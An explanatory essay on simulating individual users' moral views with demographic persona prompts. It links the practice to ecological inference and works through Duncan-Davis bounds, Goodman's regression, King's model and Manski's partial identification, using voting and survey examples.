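# Inferring individual moral preferences from demographic group data when simulating users with language models

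## From group averages to one person's moral views

A demographic persona is a prompt that tells a language model to answer as a person with stated attributes, such as age, gender, religion or country. Developers and researchers use these prompts to create simulated respondents, which answer surveys, try out chatbots or judge moral dilemmas in place of people. The method applies knowledge about groups to individuals. Statisticians have studied that step since 1950 as ecological inference, which means estimating how individuals of a given kind think or behave from aggregate data. Aggregate data are averages, percentages and other figures that describe groups or areas without the individual records behind them.

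A developer who wants to know how a health assistant handles conversations about assisted dying might write several hundred user profiles, each with an age, gender, religion and country, because recruiting that many real users is slow. One profile might describe a 60-year-old Catholic woman from Poland. If the model, given this profile, answers no when asked whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient die, the developer counts one more user who opposes assisted dying. The answer is plausible because religious people oppose euthanasia more than others on average, but the four attributes don't determine whether a particular woman who fits the profile opposes it.

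### What people use personas for

Persona prompts are the dominant way to build synthetic users, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). They have spread from political surveys to marketing, where some researchers propose "silicon samples" as cheap pools of respondents. Researchers who test assistants usually simulate users for the reason given in *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which is that studies with people are costly, slow and hard to reproduce. The paper's simulated users, whose profiles covered background and message style, reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements on maths tutoring and document writing. That is decent evidence for tutoring but not for moral views, which the tasks hardly touched.

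Simulated users also help train assistants. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the most common training partner is a model that role-plays the user. Some versions add a persona instruction, such as to be impatient. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) draws its simulated users from a dataset that follows US census statistics. It explicitly does not treat their ages and occupations as true preferences, and uses them only to shape the daily routines in which preferences later appear.

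A more demanding use of personas is to generate synthetic preference feedback, which consists of pairs of answers labelled with the one a person prefers. Developers tune assistants on such pairs. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) produced 317,200 of them from 1,586 personas. The researchers started from individual census survey records, because ordinary census tables show little about how attributes combine in one person. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote a generic answer to a question and rewrote it to suit the persona, and the researchers counted the rewrite as the persona's preference. A role-playing model agreed with that label 96% of the time. The researchers also had 80 recruits imitate a sample of the personas, and GPT-4's agreement with them mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement. Because the recruits were imitating the personas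 too, this result shows that they and the model share an idea of what such a person would want, but it doesn't check that idea against the person's own preferences.

### Measuring moral preferences

A moral preference here means a person's measured stance on what is right or what matters. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a simulation that does well on one measure may not do well on another.

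In value scales in the tradition of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, respondents read descriptions of a person and rate how much they resemble that person. The European Social Survey's *The Human Values Scale* (2023) presents the scale as a way to understand respondents' moral values. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) lists the 20 items the survey adopted for its 2025–26 round. One reads "It is important to this person never to violate rules or regulations", and answers range from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Other items concern wealth and enjoying life, so only part of the scale is moral in the everyday sense.

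The Moral Foundations Questionnaire comes closer to measuring moral judgement. It rests on the theory that people everywhere draw on a small set of moral concerns but weigh them differently. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) presents a revised version developed with data from 25 populations. It covers care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. One of the purity items is "I believe chastity is an important virtue."

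Dilemmas present a specific case rather than a principle. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, and respondents say whether diverting it is right. Survey items address an issue directly. The World Values Survey, which covers countries around the world, has respondents rate euthanasia from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Of all these instruments, this item is closest to the developer's question.

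### Robinson's two correlations

The classic warning against inferring individual traits from group figures is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Many sociologists of the 1930s and 1940s wanted to study individuals but had no individual records, so they correlated percentages for areas, such as the share of immigrants and the rate of some behaviour. Robinson used literacy data from the 1930 US census, which let him compute the correlation across both areas and individuals.

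Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was −.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy rates. Across the nine larger census divisions, the correlation was −.619. Among individuals, it was +.118. By Robinson's counts, 9.9% of foreign-born people aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. The sign changes because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. In 2011, Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong state figures and corrected −.526 to about −.46, which doesn't change the argument. Assuming that a relation between groups also holds between individuals is called the ecological fallacy, a name Hanan Selvin gave it in 1958.

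A two-by-two table illustrates Robinson's explanation. Suppose a state has 100 residents, of whom 20 are foreign-born and 10 are illiterate. All ten illiterate residents could be foreign-born, or none of them, so the illiteracy rate among foreign-born residents could be anywhere from 0 to 50% without changing the state's two percentages. Statisticians call these limits bounds. A correlation across states uses only the row and column totals of such tables, which don't determine the cell counts needed to calculate the correlation among individuals.

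Voting offers an example closer to moral views. In *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) revisit the 1968 presidential campaign of George Wallace, who ran on segregation. A survey at the time found that 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. Yet in North Carolina he did best in the counties with the most Black residents, because white voters supported him more strongly where more Black people lived. Someone who looked only at the county figures would wrongly conclude that Black voters favoured him, while the same comparison in neighbouring South Carolina would suggest the opposite.

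### Two inferences, often run together

Kuriwaki and McCartan define ecological inference as the estimation of conditional means from aggregate data. A conditional mean is the average answer among people who share a given profile. Suppose a researcher knows, for each region g of a country, the average acceptance of assisted dying, Y_g, and the Catholic share of the population, x_g. The two are tied together exactly:

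Y_g = x_g · C_g + (1 − x_g) · N_g

where C_g is the average among the region's Catholics and N_g the average among everyone else. Every region adds one equation and two unknowns, so the researcher needs assumptions or further data to get from the mixed averages to the average for Catholics. Robinson's sociologists went wrong at this step.

The developer with the simulated Polish woman takes another step after it, from the average for a kind of person to one such person. Write that person's answer as the conditional mean plus a deviation:

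Y_i = C + d_i

The deviations average to zero across the group by construction, so even knowing C exactly gives no information about d_i.

Robinson's table illustrates this, although he did not use it for this purpose. In the 1930 census counts, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, so the conditional mean is known exactly. Someone who simulated every immigrant as illiterate, because illiteracy was three times as common among immigrants as among the native-born, would have been wrong about nine in ten. The sensible guess for an immigrant was "literate", the same as for anyone else. Squaring the individual correlation of .118 gives an explained share of 1.4%, which is the fraction of all variation that lies between the two groups rather than within them.

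How much individual views on euthanasia differ from the national average depends on the country. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for Taiwan, from interviews in 2019, the unweighted mean on the ten-point item is 6.1. Only 9.4% of respondents chose 6, and about six in ten were more than one point away from it. "Never justifiable" was chosen by 10.5% and "always justifiable" by 14.1%. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for Jordan, from 2018, 83.7% chose "never justifiable", so a persona that always gave this answer would match most Jordanians. Czechia in 2022 resembles Taiwan, with no single answer above 15.4% in the World Values Survey data. Adding religion, age and gender to the profile will narrow these country-wide spreads, and how much they narrow determines how well a persona can represent one person's view.

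### What a simulation may try to recover

Someone running a simulation may want to know the group's average, the spread and structure of views within the group, or a particular person's answer. Structure means how views go together, for instance whether the people who accept euthanasia also put little weight on purity.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) draws nearly the same distinctions and illustrates them by shuffling simulated answers. Shuffling the answers to one question among the people they are meant to represent leaves the average and spread unchanged but destroys the match with each person. Shuffling each question separately also breaks the links between one person's answers, while moving each person's whole set of answers together preserves them. A study that checks only averages or distributions would not detect the difference. Of the 52 empirical papers that Ahn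 and colleagues reviewed, 35 tested averages alone, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

These aims can conflict. Suppose 60% of the people with some profile oppose assisted dying, and a simulation has only that profile to work from. If it always answers "oppose", it agrees with 60% of them but shows no disagreement within the group. If it draws answers at random in a 60 to 40 ratio, it reproduces the split but agrees with the person it simulates only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports a similar tension in models fine-tuned on human answers, where a better match to the distribution can reduce accuracy on single responses. Persona prompts often produce answers that are too uniform. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two personas with the same sex, age band, education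 and region picked an identical pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents matched on those attributes.

The average is the easiest of these targets, and models can estimate it surprisingly well. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) had models estimate the percentage of women, men or non-binary people who would find an online comment toxic, then compared the estimates with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For the female group, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. One woman's rating correctly reports her own view but is a noisy estimate of the group's, with an expected squared error equal to the variance within the group. A model's estimate is more accurate than hers whenever the model's squared bias and variance add up to less than that. Greater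 disagreement within a group therefore makes it easier for a model to estimate the average better than a single member does, but it also makes the average a worse guide to any one member's view.

Some builders of persona methods explicitly distinguish predicting a group's opinions from predicting one person's. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses fictitious personas to estimate aggregate opinion and disclaims any use for predicting an identifiable person's beliefs. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) scores accuracy for each respondent separately from fidelity to the population, on the ground that neither measure can replace the other.

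### How far the comparison with ecological inference goes

A language model inferring one person's views from a group average faces the same problem as a statistician. Any method that receives only a profile must treat everyone with that profile alike, apart from randomness in its output, so the variation in their views limits its accuracy. More information about the person can raise that limit, but a more capable model can't.

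A language model can have more direct evidence of the conditional mean than a statistician doing ecological inference, who has area totals and little else. Its training text includes what individuals wrote about their own views, along with published survey results. A table of attitudes to euthanasia by religion, for example, already contains the conditional means, so a model that has learned it doesn't need to infer them from mixed averages. But the training text also contains stereotypes. Amin and colleagues expect errors to grow as the target group becomes rarer or more specific, because the evidence about it is thin or skewed by stereotype. What outsiders say about a group may also differ from what its members say. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes one test for this, in which Wang, Morgenstern and colleagues collected answers from 3,200 people across 16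 identities and measured whether a model's answers were closer to those of group members or outsiders.

Simulated answers also don't have to match any known total. With area data, the true averages for Catholics and for everyone else must combine to give the region's known total, so a statistician can reject estimates that don't. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, the share of personas choosing an option differed from the share in the human survey by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups, and no group's average gap was below 21. On the one divisive question, about environmental policy, the personas put pairs of groups in the right order in 10 of 22 comparisons, slightly worse than chance.

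The profile may also have almost no effect on the model's answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error under natural prompting, and not reliably towards the target group's real views. Such a model would answer for the Catholic woman from Poland roughly as it would for any other profile. This differs from the mistake of Robinson's sociologists, who relied too heavily on group figures.

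## What group averages can and cannot pin down

The equation given earlier for a region's Catholics and everyone else is what statisticians call the accounting identity. It is bookkeeping. Add up the answers of the region's Catholics, add up the answers of everyone else, and divide both sums by the number of residents. The Catholics' sum equals their number times their average, so after the division it becomes their share of the population times their average. The same goes for the other residents, which gives

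y = x · C + (1 − x) · N

where y is the region's average, x the group's share of the population, C the group's own average and N the average among everyone outside it. Kuriwaki and McCartan prove the version for any number of groups. The identity holds exactly, without any statistical model, and the "regions" can just as well be age bands or occupations.

### Bounds from one region's totals

One equation can't fix two unknowns, but it does restrict them when answers have a lowest and a highest possible value. Score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so that every average is a share between 0 and 1, and solve for C:

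C = (y − (1 − x) · N) / x

C is largest if nobody outside the group says yes (N = 0) and smallest if everybody outside it does (N = 1). C is also a share itself, so it has to stay between 0 and 1. Together these limits give

max(0, (y − (1 − x)) / x) ≤ C ≤ min(1, y / x)

Duncan and Davis published this reasoning in 1953, three years after Robinson's paper, and the limits are called the Duncan-Davis bounds. The bounds hold without any assumption about how people think. The known totals can't give tighter bounds, because every value between the limits fits those totals.

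Suppose 70% of a region's residents oppose some practice and 60% are religious. Out of 100 residents, the 40 who aren't religious can account for at most 40 of the 70 opponents, so at least 30 of the 60 religious residents must oppose the practice, and all 60 might. Opposition among religious residents is therefore between 50% and 100%. Similarly, at least 10 of the 40 nonreligious residents must oppose it, and all 40 might, so opposition among them is between 25% and 100%.

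The two ranges depend on each other. If half of the religious residents oppose the practice, all of the nonreligious residents must oppose it too. If all of the religious residents oppose it, a quarter of the nonreligious residents do. Opposition among religious residents could therefore be anywhere from 50 points lower than among nonreligious residents to 75 points higher. It could also be 70% in both groups. Any single region's totals are consistent with equal rates of opposition in both groups, so one region's totals can never establish that the groups differ.

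Bounds are most informative about large groups. The formula gives the full range from 0 to 1 whenever y lies between x and 1 − x, which for a group with 10% of the population means any overall figure from 10% to 90%. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, reproduce Duncan and Davis's example of women employed in Chicago in 1940. Of 409,853 women, 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were nonwhite. These totals put the share of white women in domestic service between 1.6% and 8.8%, but the share of nonwhite women could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Overall figures are just as uninformative for a persona from a small religious minority on almost any question that divides a country.

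Adding data from more areas does not in itself remove the indeterminacy, because each area adds two unknowns of its own. But splitting a region into areas with different make-ups can tighten the bounds on a group's overall average. Suppose the region above consists of two equally large halves. In the first, 90% are religious and 85% oppose the practice. In the second, 30% are religious and 55% oppose it. Opposition among the religious must then be between 83% and 94% in the first half, but could be anywhere from 0 to 100% in the second. Three quarters of the region's religious people live in the first half, so weighting each half's bounds by its share of religious people gives 62.5% to 96% for the region, instead of 50% to 100%. If the religious and the non-religious lived in entirely separate areas, the bounds would narrow to the true figures.

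### Combined attributes

A persona usually has more than one attribute. For a 60-year-old Catholic woman from Poland, a published table may give the averages for Catholics, for women and for older people, but not for older Catholic women.

Suppose half of a population is religious, 30% are over 60, and 20% are both. In a survey, 70% of the religious and 60% of the over-60s hold a certain view. Out of 100 people, 50 are religious and 35 of those hold the view. At most 30 of the 35 are aged 60 or under, so at least 5 of the 20 religious over-60s hold it. The age figure gives tighter bounds. Of the 30 people over 60, 18 hold the view and only 10 aren't religious, so at least 8 and at most 18 of the religious over-60s hold it. The share of religious over-60s who hold the view could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

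Even if a view is common among religious people and among old people, those averages don't show that it is more common still among people who are both. The share in the combined group could be as low as 40%, which is below the share in either single group. This would happen if nearly all younger religious people and older non-religious people held the view.

Even this range depends on knowing that 20% of the population belongs to both groups. Without that figure, the overlap could be anything up to 30%, and the share among religious over-60s could be anything from 0 to 100%. This is a good reason to build personas from individual census records, as Castricato and colleagues did for their synthetic preference data, although such records show only how groups overlap, not what people's views are.

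The problem is just as severe with real figures. Li, Litvin and Manski (2022), in *Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups*, studied it in medicine, where journals report a drug's results by sex or by age but seldom for combinations of the two. They used a large trial of a diabetes drug and looked at age, sex and a measure of blood sugar. In each of the six single-attribute groups, between 9.1% and 11.4% of patients on the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. The bounds on the rate for each of the eight combinations, such as older women with high blood sugar, ran from about 0 to about 100%, although a reader would probably assume a rate near 10%.

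Counting equations and unknowns suggests why group averages cannot pin down the averages for combined profiles. With K two-valued attributes there are 2^K combined profiles, each with an unknown average and an unknown share of the population, so there are 2^(K+1) unknowns. The published figures supply 4K equations. Three attributes give 12 equations for 16 unknowns, and ten give 40 equations for 2,048 unknowns.

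### The general problem

Cross and Manski (2000), in *Regressions, Short and Long*, treat all of these cases as one problem. A researcher knows how answers vary with attributes x and how another attribute z is distributed among people with each x, usually from two separate datasets. The researcher wants the "long" regression, the average answer given both x and z. Cross and Manski derive the set of all long regressions consistent with this information, called the identification region. For one group and a yes/no question, this region is the Duncan-Davis interval.

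Their method also covers answers on a scale. A group's average is lowest if its members gave the lowest answers in the population, and highest if they gave the highest. If a quarter of a population chooses each of 1, 4, 7 and 10 on a ten-point item, a group that makes up half of the population must average between 2.5 and 8.5, and a group that makes up a quarter could average anything from 1 to 10. With several groups, giving each group in turn the lowest remaining answers, and repeating this for every order of the groups, produces the corners of the region of possible averages.

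Manski (2018), in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*, applies the theory to a doctor assessing one patient. A standard tool gives a 40-year-old white woman with a certain medical history a 9.0% lifetime risk of invasive breast cancer. The doctor then asks about alcohol, which the tool leaves out. About 3.4% of women are heavy drinkers, and Manski assumes the same share among women like this patient. The bounds on her risk are then 5.8% to 9.3% if she isn't a heavy drinker and 0 to 100% if she is.

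So the doctor starts with an exact figure, learns something relevant about the patient, and may end up with no usable figure. Manski identifies this as a case of dilation, in which conditioning on more information makes a probability less precise. Adding attributes to a persona makes it look more like a real person, but unless someone has surveyed people with that combination of attributes, the available averages constrain the answer less with each one added.

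The doctor could ignore the drinking or use judgement to adjust the risk. Manski cites a 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, which found that clinicians who made such adjustments did no better than the statistical prediction made without the extra information. Dawes and his colleagues thought clinicians gave that information too much weight. A language model makes a similar adjustment when it answers for a profile that no survey has tabulated. It may well do this better than the clinicians did, but we can't tell from the group averages.

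### What a known average leaves open

Even a researcher who knows the exact conditional mean for a profile generally cannot tell from it how much individual answers vary. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mean of 0.5 fits a group in which everyone answers 0.5, where the variance is 0, and a group in which half answer 0 and half answer 1, where the variance is 0.25. In general, a mean of m allows any variance from 0 to m(1 − m). The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number itself, so the average of the squared answers is at most m. The variance is that average minus m², so it is at most m − m², or m(1 − m).

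Very different sets of answers can produce the same group mean. On the World Values Survey's euthanasia item, Taiwan's mean of 6.1 would fit a country in which nine in ten people choose 6 and the rest choose 7. It would also fit one in which 57% say euthanasia is always justifiable and 43% say it never is. Neither is close to the actual answers. A simulation could therefore match the Taiwanese mean and still wrongly represent the population as agreeing on euthanasia or as split into two camps.

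Group averages also don't determine which views go together. Suppose half of the people with some profile accept euthanasia and half think chastity is an important virtue. Each person might hold exactly one of these views, or half the group might hold both and the other half neither. The correlation between the views is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. As with a region's totals, if shares p and q of the group hold the two views, the share holding both must lie between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). These limits are called the Fréchet bounds.

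As a questionnaire gets longer, group averages quickly become less informative about how people combine their answers. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the ten averages place only ten constraints on how common each set is. Simulating a user with a coherent moral outlook, and not just individually plausible answers, requires more information about how common those sets are.

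A single yes/no item is an exception, because its mean fixes the distribution. If 70% oppose a practice, then 30% don't, and the variance is 0.21. A simulation that matches the average on such an item therefore also matches the spread, which isn't true on a ten-point scale. But the average still doesn't identify which people make up the 70%.

### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

To get a more precise answer than the bounds, a researcher has to add assumptions, some of which simply limit how much groups can differ. In the breast cancer example, Manski first assumes that heavy drinking doesn't lower the risk, which moves the range for heavy drinkers from 0–100% to 9–100%. He then supposes that a doctor also believes the risk for other women is at least 8%, which narrows the range for heavy drinkers to 9–37%. Because the accounting identity ties the two groups together, a modest assumption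 about a large group can greatly narrow the range for a small one.

Li and colleagues similarly assumed, for the diabetes trial, that rates for profiles differing in only one attribute lie within five percentage points of each other. The bounds for patients on the drug, which had covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%, shrank to at most about 13.5 points wide. The researchers say they don't assert this assumption and use it only as an illustration. They also cite Manski's Law of Diminishing Credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

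Other assumptions concern how a group's views vary from place to place. The strictest is that they don't vary at all, which yields a single estimate, as in Goodman's regression method from 1953. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, relax it. They let each group's average rise or fall with the group's share of the area, as long as it does so along a straight line on average:

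C = c₀ + c₁ · x and N = n₀ + n₁ · x

They call these linear contextual effects. Substituting both lines into the accounting identity gives a curve for the area's average:

y = n₀ + (c₀ − n₀ + n₁) · x + (c₁ − n₁) · x²

A researcher can estimate this curve's three coefficients from area data, but the two lines have four unknowns, so one of them, say the slope n₁, remains free. Earlier researchers picked a value for it, while Jiang and colleagues limit it by requiring the line for N to stay within the Duncan-Davis bounds across the range of x, which rules out steep slopes.

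In one of their examples, 10% of people accept some practice in each of many equally sized areas, and the religious share of those areas is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The Duncan-Davis bounds then put acceptance among the religious between 1% and 19%. Now assume that acceptance among the non-religious changes linearly with an area's religious share. The line must start at 10%, because everyone in an area with no religious residents is non-religious, and its slope can only lie between −0.1 and 0.1. This narrows the range for the religious to between 6.7% and 13.3%.

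The journal version, *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2019), tests the method on 8,430 datasets with known true answers. In the 88% that met the paper's rule for using the method, the new bounds were on average about 44% narrower than the Duncan-Davis bounds and contained the true answer about 99% of the time. For the remaining 12%, the method uses the Duncan-Davis bounds instead.

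This is strong evidence that the assumption is often harmless, at least for the kind of data they tested. The 459 datasets in the 2018 version mostly covered topics such as literacy, school attendance, mortality and voter registration, and moral views may not vary across areas in the same way. The gain is also modest, since a 44% cut would still leave a 50-point range 28 points wide.

A claim about the direction of a difference is often easier to defend than one about its size or shape. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) considers whether members of a group score higher or lower than their neighbours in the same area, and whether people from the same group score higher or lower in areas where the group is more common. If both differences point the same way, the local context amplifies the difference between the groups, which the paper calls contextual reinforcement.

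One study used totals for 3,115 US counties to estimate how far Covid-19 vaccination rates differed between Republicans and other voters. Without assumptions, the rate among Republicans could be anywhere from 77.4 percentage points lower to 52.8 points higher. Two extreme assumptions each give a single figure. If party makes no difference within a county, Republicans' rate was 5.5 points lower, purely because of where they live. If place makes no difference within a party, the whole trend across counties reflects individuals' party, and Republicans' rate was 47.9 points lower. If party and place both affect the rate in the same direction, an assumption called contextual reinforcement, the true gap lies between these two figures. That range is 67% narrower than the original and excludes zero, so under this assumption the county data show that Republicans had the lower rate.

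The researchers supported the assumption by linking health records to voter registration for about 1.3 million people. Within counties, Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated, and members of both parties were less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties. This is good support, although people whose records could be linked may differ from the rest. However, the team needed individual records to justify an inference from aggregate data.

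Reinforcement seems plausible for many moral views, since people influence their neighbours. But in George Wallace's 1968 vote in North Carolina, the two directions were opposed, so assuming reinforcement would have given the wrong direction for the racial gap. Religious and secular people may likewise harden their views when they live among many of the other group, and area averages alone wouldn't show whether they had.

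### Whether wide bounds are useful

Bounds are usually criticized as too wide to use. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) make this criticism in passing in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, before developing their own estimator, and add that the intervals for different groups almost always overlap. This is a serious limitation because most people who use ecological inference want to know whether groups differ. Within a single area, the intervals always overlap because the totals are always consistent with the groups having the same average. Across many areas, the overlap disappears only when the groups live largely apart.

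Cho and Manski reply that the width of the bounds is a finding, because it shows how much any more precise answer depends on assumptions. They give an example with two voting precincts. If the Democrat's support within each racial group was the same in both precincts, the totals imply that 19% of Black voters backed the Democrat. If instead race made no difference to voting within each precinct, the figure is 60% in one precinct and 51% in the other. The data give no reason to prefer either assumption. Researchers who disagree about assumptions can still all accept the bounds, which Cho and Manski call a "domain of consensus".

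This reply seems right, but it doesn't narrow the bounds. If a model outputs 65% as the share of religious over-60s who hold a view, and the only relevant surveys are those in the example above, that figure is one of many between 40% and 90% that fit. It may rest on better evidence, such as the writing of religious people over 60, but agreement with the published averages can't confirm the figure. The bounds can still rule out some errors, such as a simulated share of 30% or 95%.

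How narrow the bounds need to be also depends on the decision. Manski shows that a doctor choosing between monitoring and aggressive treatment needs to know only whether the patient's risk is above a certain threshold, and a wide range may lie entirely on one side of it. In the region where 70% oppose a practice and 60% are religious, a developer can conclude that at least half of religious users oppose it, because the lower bound is 50%. But the developer can't tell whether religious users oppose it more than other users do, even with more precise measurements of the same two percentages.

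## Estimates from group averages, tested against individual records

Bounds seldom show whether religious users oppose a practice more than other users do. To get a single figure for each group, a researcher has to assume something about how the group's views vary from area to area. Researchers usually can't check the result, but some US states publish individual voter records that contain the true answer. Several estimates checked against such records were off by ten points or more.

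### Goodman's regression

Leo Goodman's method from 1953 compares areas with different make-ups. Suppose that in one area 20% of residents are religious and 40% of residents oppose assisted dying, while in another 60% are religious and 56% oppose it. Assume that religious people oppose it at the same rate C in both areas, and everyone else at the same rate N. The accounting identity then gives two equations with only two unknowns:

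0.40 = 0.2 · C + 0.8 · N

0.56 = 0.6 · C + 0.4 · N

The solution is C = 72% and N = 32%. If we plot opposition against the religious share, the two areas lie on a line that rises 0.4 points for each additional point of religious residents. The line's height is C at a share of 100% and N at 0%. With hundreds of areas the points scatter, so the researcher fits the line that comes closest to them and uses its heights at 100% and 0% to estimate C and N.

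The two rates can vary between areas as long as the variation has nothing to do with how common the group is. Let C_g be the rate among religious residents of area g, x_g their share of its population and s_g its number of residents. The requirement is

E[C_g | x_g, s_g] = E[C_g]

and the same for N_g. The right side is the average over all areas, and the left side is the average over areas with a given share and size. Kuriwaki and McCartan call this coarsening completely at random, because adding people up coarsens their individual answers into one area figure.

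In a voting rights suit against Los Angeles County, which came to trial in 1989, the plaintiffs had to show that Hispanic and other residents voted differently. Ballots are secret, so their experts estimated each group's support for candidates with Goodman's regression. For a Hispanic candidate in the 1982 primary for sheriff, the regression line put support at 7.4% of registered voters where the Hispanic share was 0%, and at 18.4% where it was 100%. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990) pointed out in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights* that the 18.4% figure then has to apply to all Hispanic voters, rich or poor, in the suburbs or the barrio. This is a strong requirement. In a state assembly race, the same method put a candidate's support among Hispanic voters at 231%.

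### The neighbourhood model

Freedman and colleagues countered with the opposite assumption, that groups living in the same area vote alike. Under this neighbourhood model, C_g and N_g both equal the area's average y_g, and groups differ overall only because they live in different places. If a precinct (a small voting district) has 100 Hispanic and 400 other voters and a candidate gets 90 votes, the model assigns 18 of them to the Hispanic voters.

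Suppose each of the two areas in the assisted dying example has 1,000 residents. The neighbourhood model counts 40% of the 200 religious residents in the first area as opponents, and 56% of the 600 in the second. That makes 416 of 800 religious residents, or 52%, compared with 45% of everyone else. The model therefore gives a gap of 7 points, while Goodman's regression gave 40 from the same data. The study of Covid-19 vaccination by party also used the assumptions behind these two methods as its extremes.

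Both models fit the two areas perfectly, and both would still fit perfectly if there were many areas on a straight line. The line could rise because religious people differ from their neighbours or because everyone in religious areas differs from people elsewhere, and more data of the same kind can't separate these explanations.

Los Angeles records showed each voter's party registration, so the estimates could be checked. The true share of registered Democrats was 66.8% among Hispanic voters and 53.5% among others, a gap of about 13 points. Goodman's regression gave 80.5% and 50.1%, which more than doubles the gap. The neighbourhood model gave 61.0% and 54.5%, which halves it. The regression failed because about 90% of Hispanic voters in heavily Hispanic precincts were Democrats, compared with about 54% in precincts with few Hispanics.

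The team consulted for the county's lawyers, and a model that makes ethnic groups look alike suited the county's case. That doesn't affect the registration figures, but it is a reason not to take them as evidence that the neighbourhood model is better in general. A further difficulty, as Kuriwaki and McCartan note, is that if the model holds for precincts, it generally can't hold for the counties those precincts make up.

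### Aggregation bias and the Wallace vote

The Los Angeles error is an example of aggregation bias, which arises when members of the same group differ depending on the make-up of the area where they are counted. The bias can be large enough to reverse the sign of a difference, as in George Wallace's 1968 presidential campaign.

Across South Carolina's counties, a line plotting Wallace's vote share against the Black share of the population slopes down, correctly suggesting that Black voters didn't support him. In North Carolina, white voters supported Wallace more in counties with larger Black populations, so the line slopes up and wrongly suggests that Black voters supported him.

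Suppose no Black voter supports Wallace, while white support for him is 20% in a county that is 10% Black and 30% in a county that is 30% Black. His overall support is then 18% in the first county and 21% in the second. A line through these two points predicts 31.5% support in an all-Black county and 16.5% in an all-white one. Goodman's regression would therefore wrongly estimate that Black voters were almost twice as likely as white voters to support a segregationist.

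Kuriwaki and McCartan extended the analysis to the eleven former Confederate states and adjusted for state, farming, education and income. The estimated difference between white and non-white support still had the wrong sign, at about −10 points.

### King's model and the dispute over it

Gary King's model became the best-known alternative to Goodman's regression. It starts with the pairs of values that the accounting identity permits in each area. In the first area of the assisted dying example, opposition among the religious could be anything from 0 to 100%. Each value fixes opposition among the rest, which falls from 50% to 25% as religious opposition rises from 0 to 100%. The possible pairs form a line on a graph with one axis for each group, both running from 0 to 100%. Each area has one such line.

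King then assumes that the true pairs follow a bell-shaped distribution with a single centre, cut off at the edges of the square. His method finds the centre and spread that best fit all the lines together. It then estimates each area's pair from the part of the distribution that lies along that area's line. The average of these estimates, weighted by the number of group members in each area, is the estimate for the whole group.

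Because every estimate stays on its area's line and inside the square, the model can't produce a rate of 231%. If an area's bounds are narrow, its estimate can't be far off. However, the model uses the same distribution for areas with few religious people and areas with many, so it relies on the same assumption as Goodman's regression.

In the preface to *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, King (1997) nevertheless promised "a method of inferring individual behavior from aggregate data that works in practice". He conceded that no method would be exactly right every time, so he offered diagnostics and realistic measures of uncertainty. The National Science Foundation, which had funded the work, issued a press release, and the *New York Times* covered it. In a review, the political scientist Douglas Rivers attributed the attention to King's bold claim to do something that seemed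 impossible.

In *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), a reprint of their 1998 review, Freedman, Klein and colleagues called the announcement premature. On their test data, where the answers were known, King's estimates were far from the truth and similar to those from Goodman's regression, while the neighbourhood model came closer. King replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999) that the reviewers had misunderstood his approach and their own analyses, and had refused his and the editor's requests for their data and software. In *Rejoinder to King* (2009), Freedman and his co-authors answered that the method works when its assumptions hold, but that its diagnostics don't show whether they do.

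King's complaint about the data is fair, since readers couldn't check the review's results. But Cho reached much the same conclusion in *Iff the Assumption Fits* by repeating King's own simulations, so the criticism doesn't depend on the review's results. Violating the model's assumptions about the shape of the distribution, or about neighbouring areas being unrelated, did little harm to the estimates, but aggregation bias made them badly wrong. In 250 simulated datasets where both groups' true rate was 50%, King's estimates were on average 25 standard errors from the truth for one group and about 15 for the other, compared with about 19 and 11 for Goodman's regression. King had described this set-up as a worst case because its bounds are wide.

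Cho also tried real data, including a 1984 survey of 1,646 Californians, whom Cho grouped into 30 precincts to estimate the share of college graduates by race. The true shares were 53% for Black and 51% for white respondents. Goodman's regression gave 23% and 60%, and King's model gave 34% and 57%. The standard error for the Black estimate in King's model was 40 points, so a careful user would not have relied on it. But the recommended diagnostics did not clearly indicate a problem.

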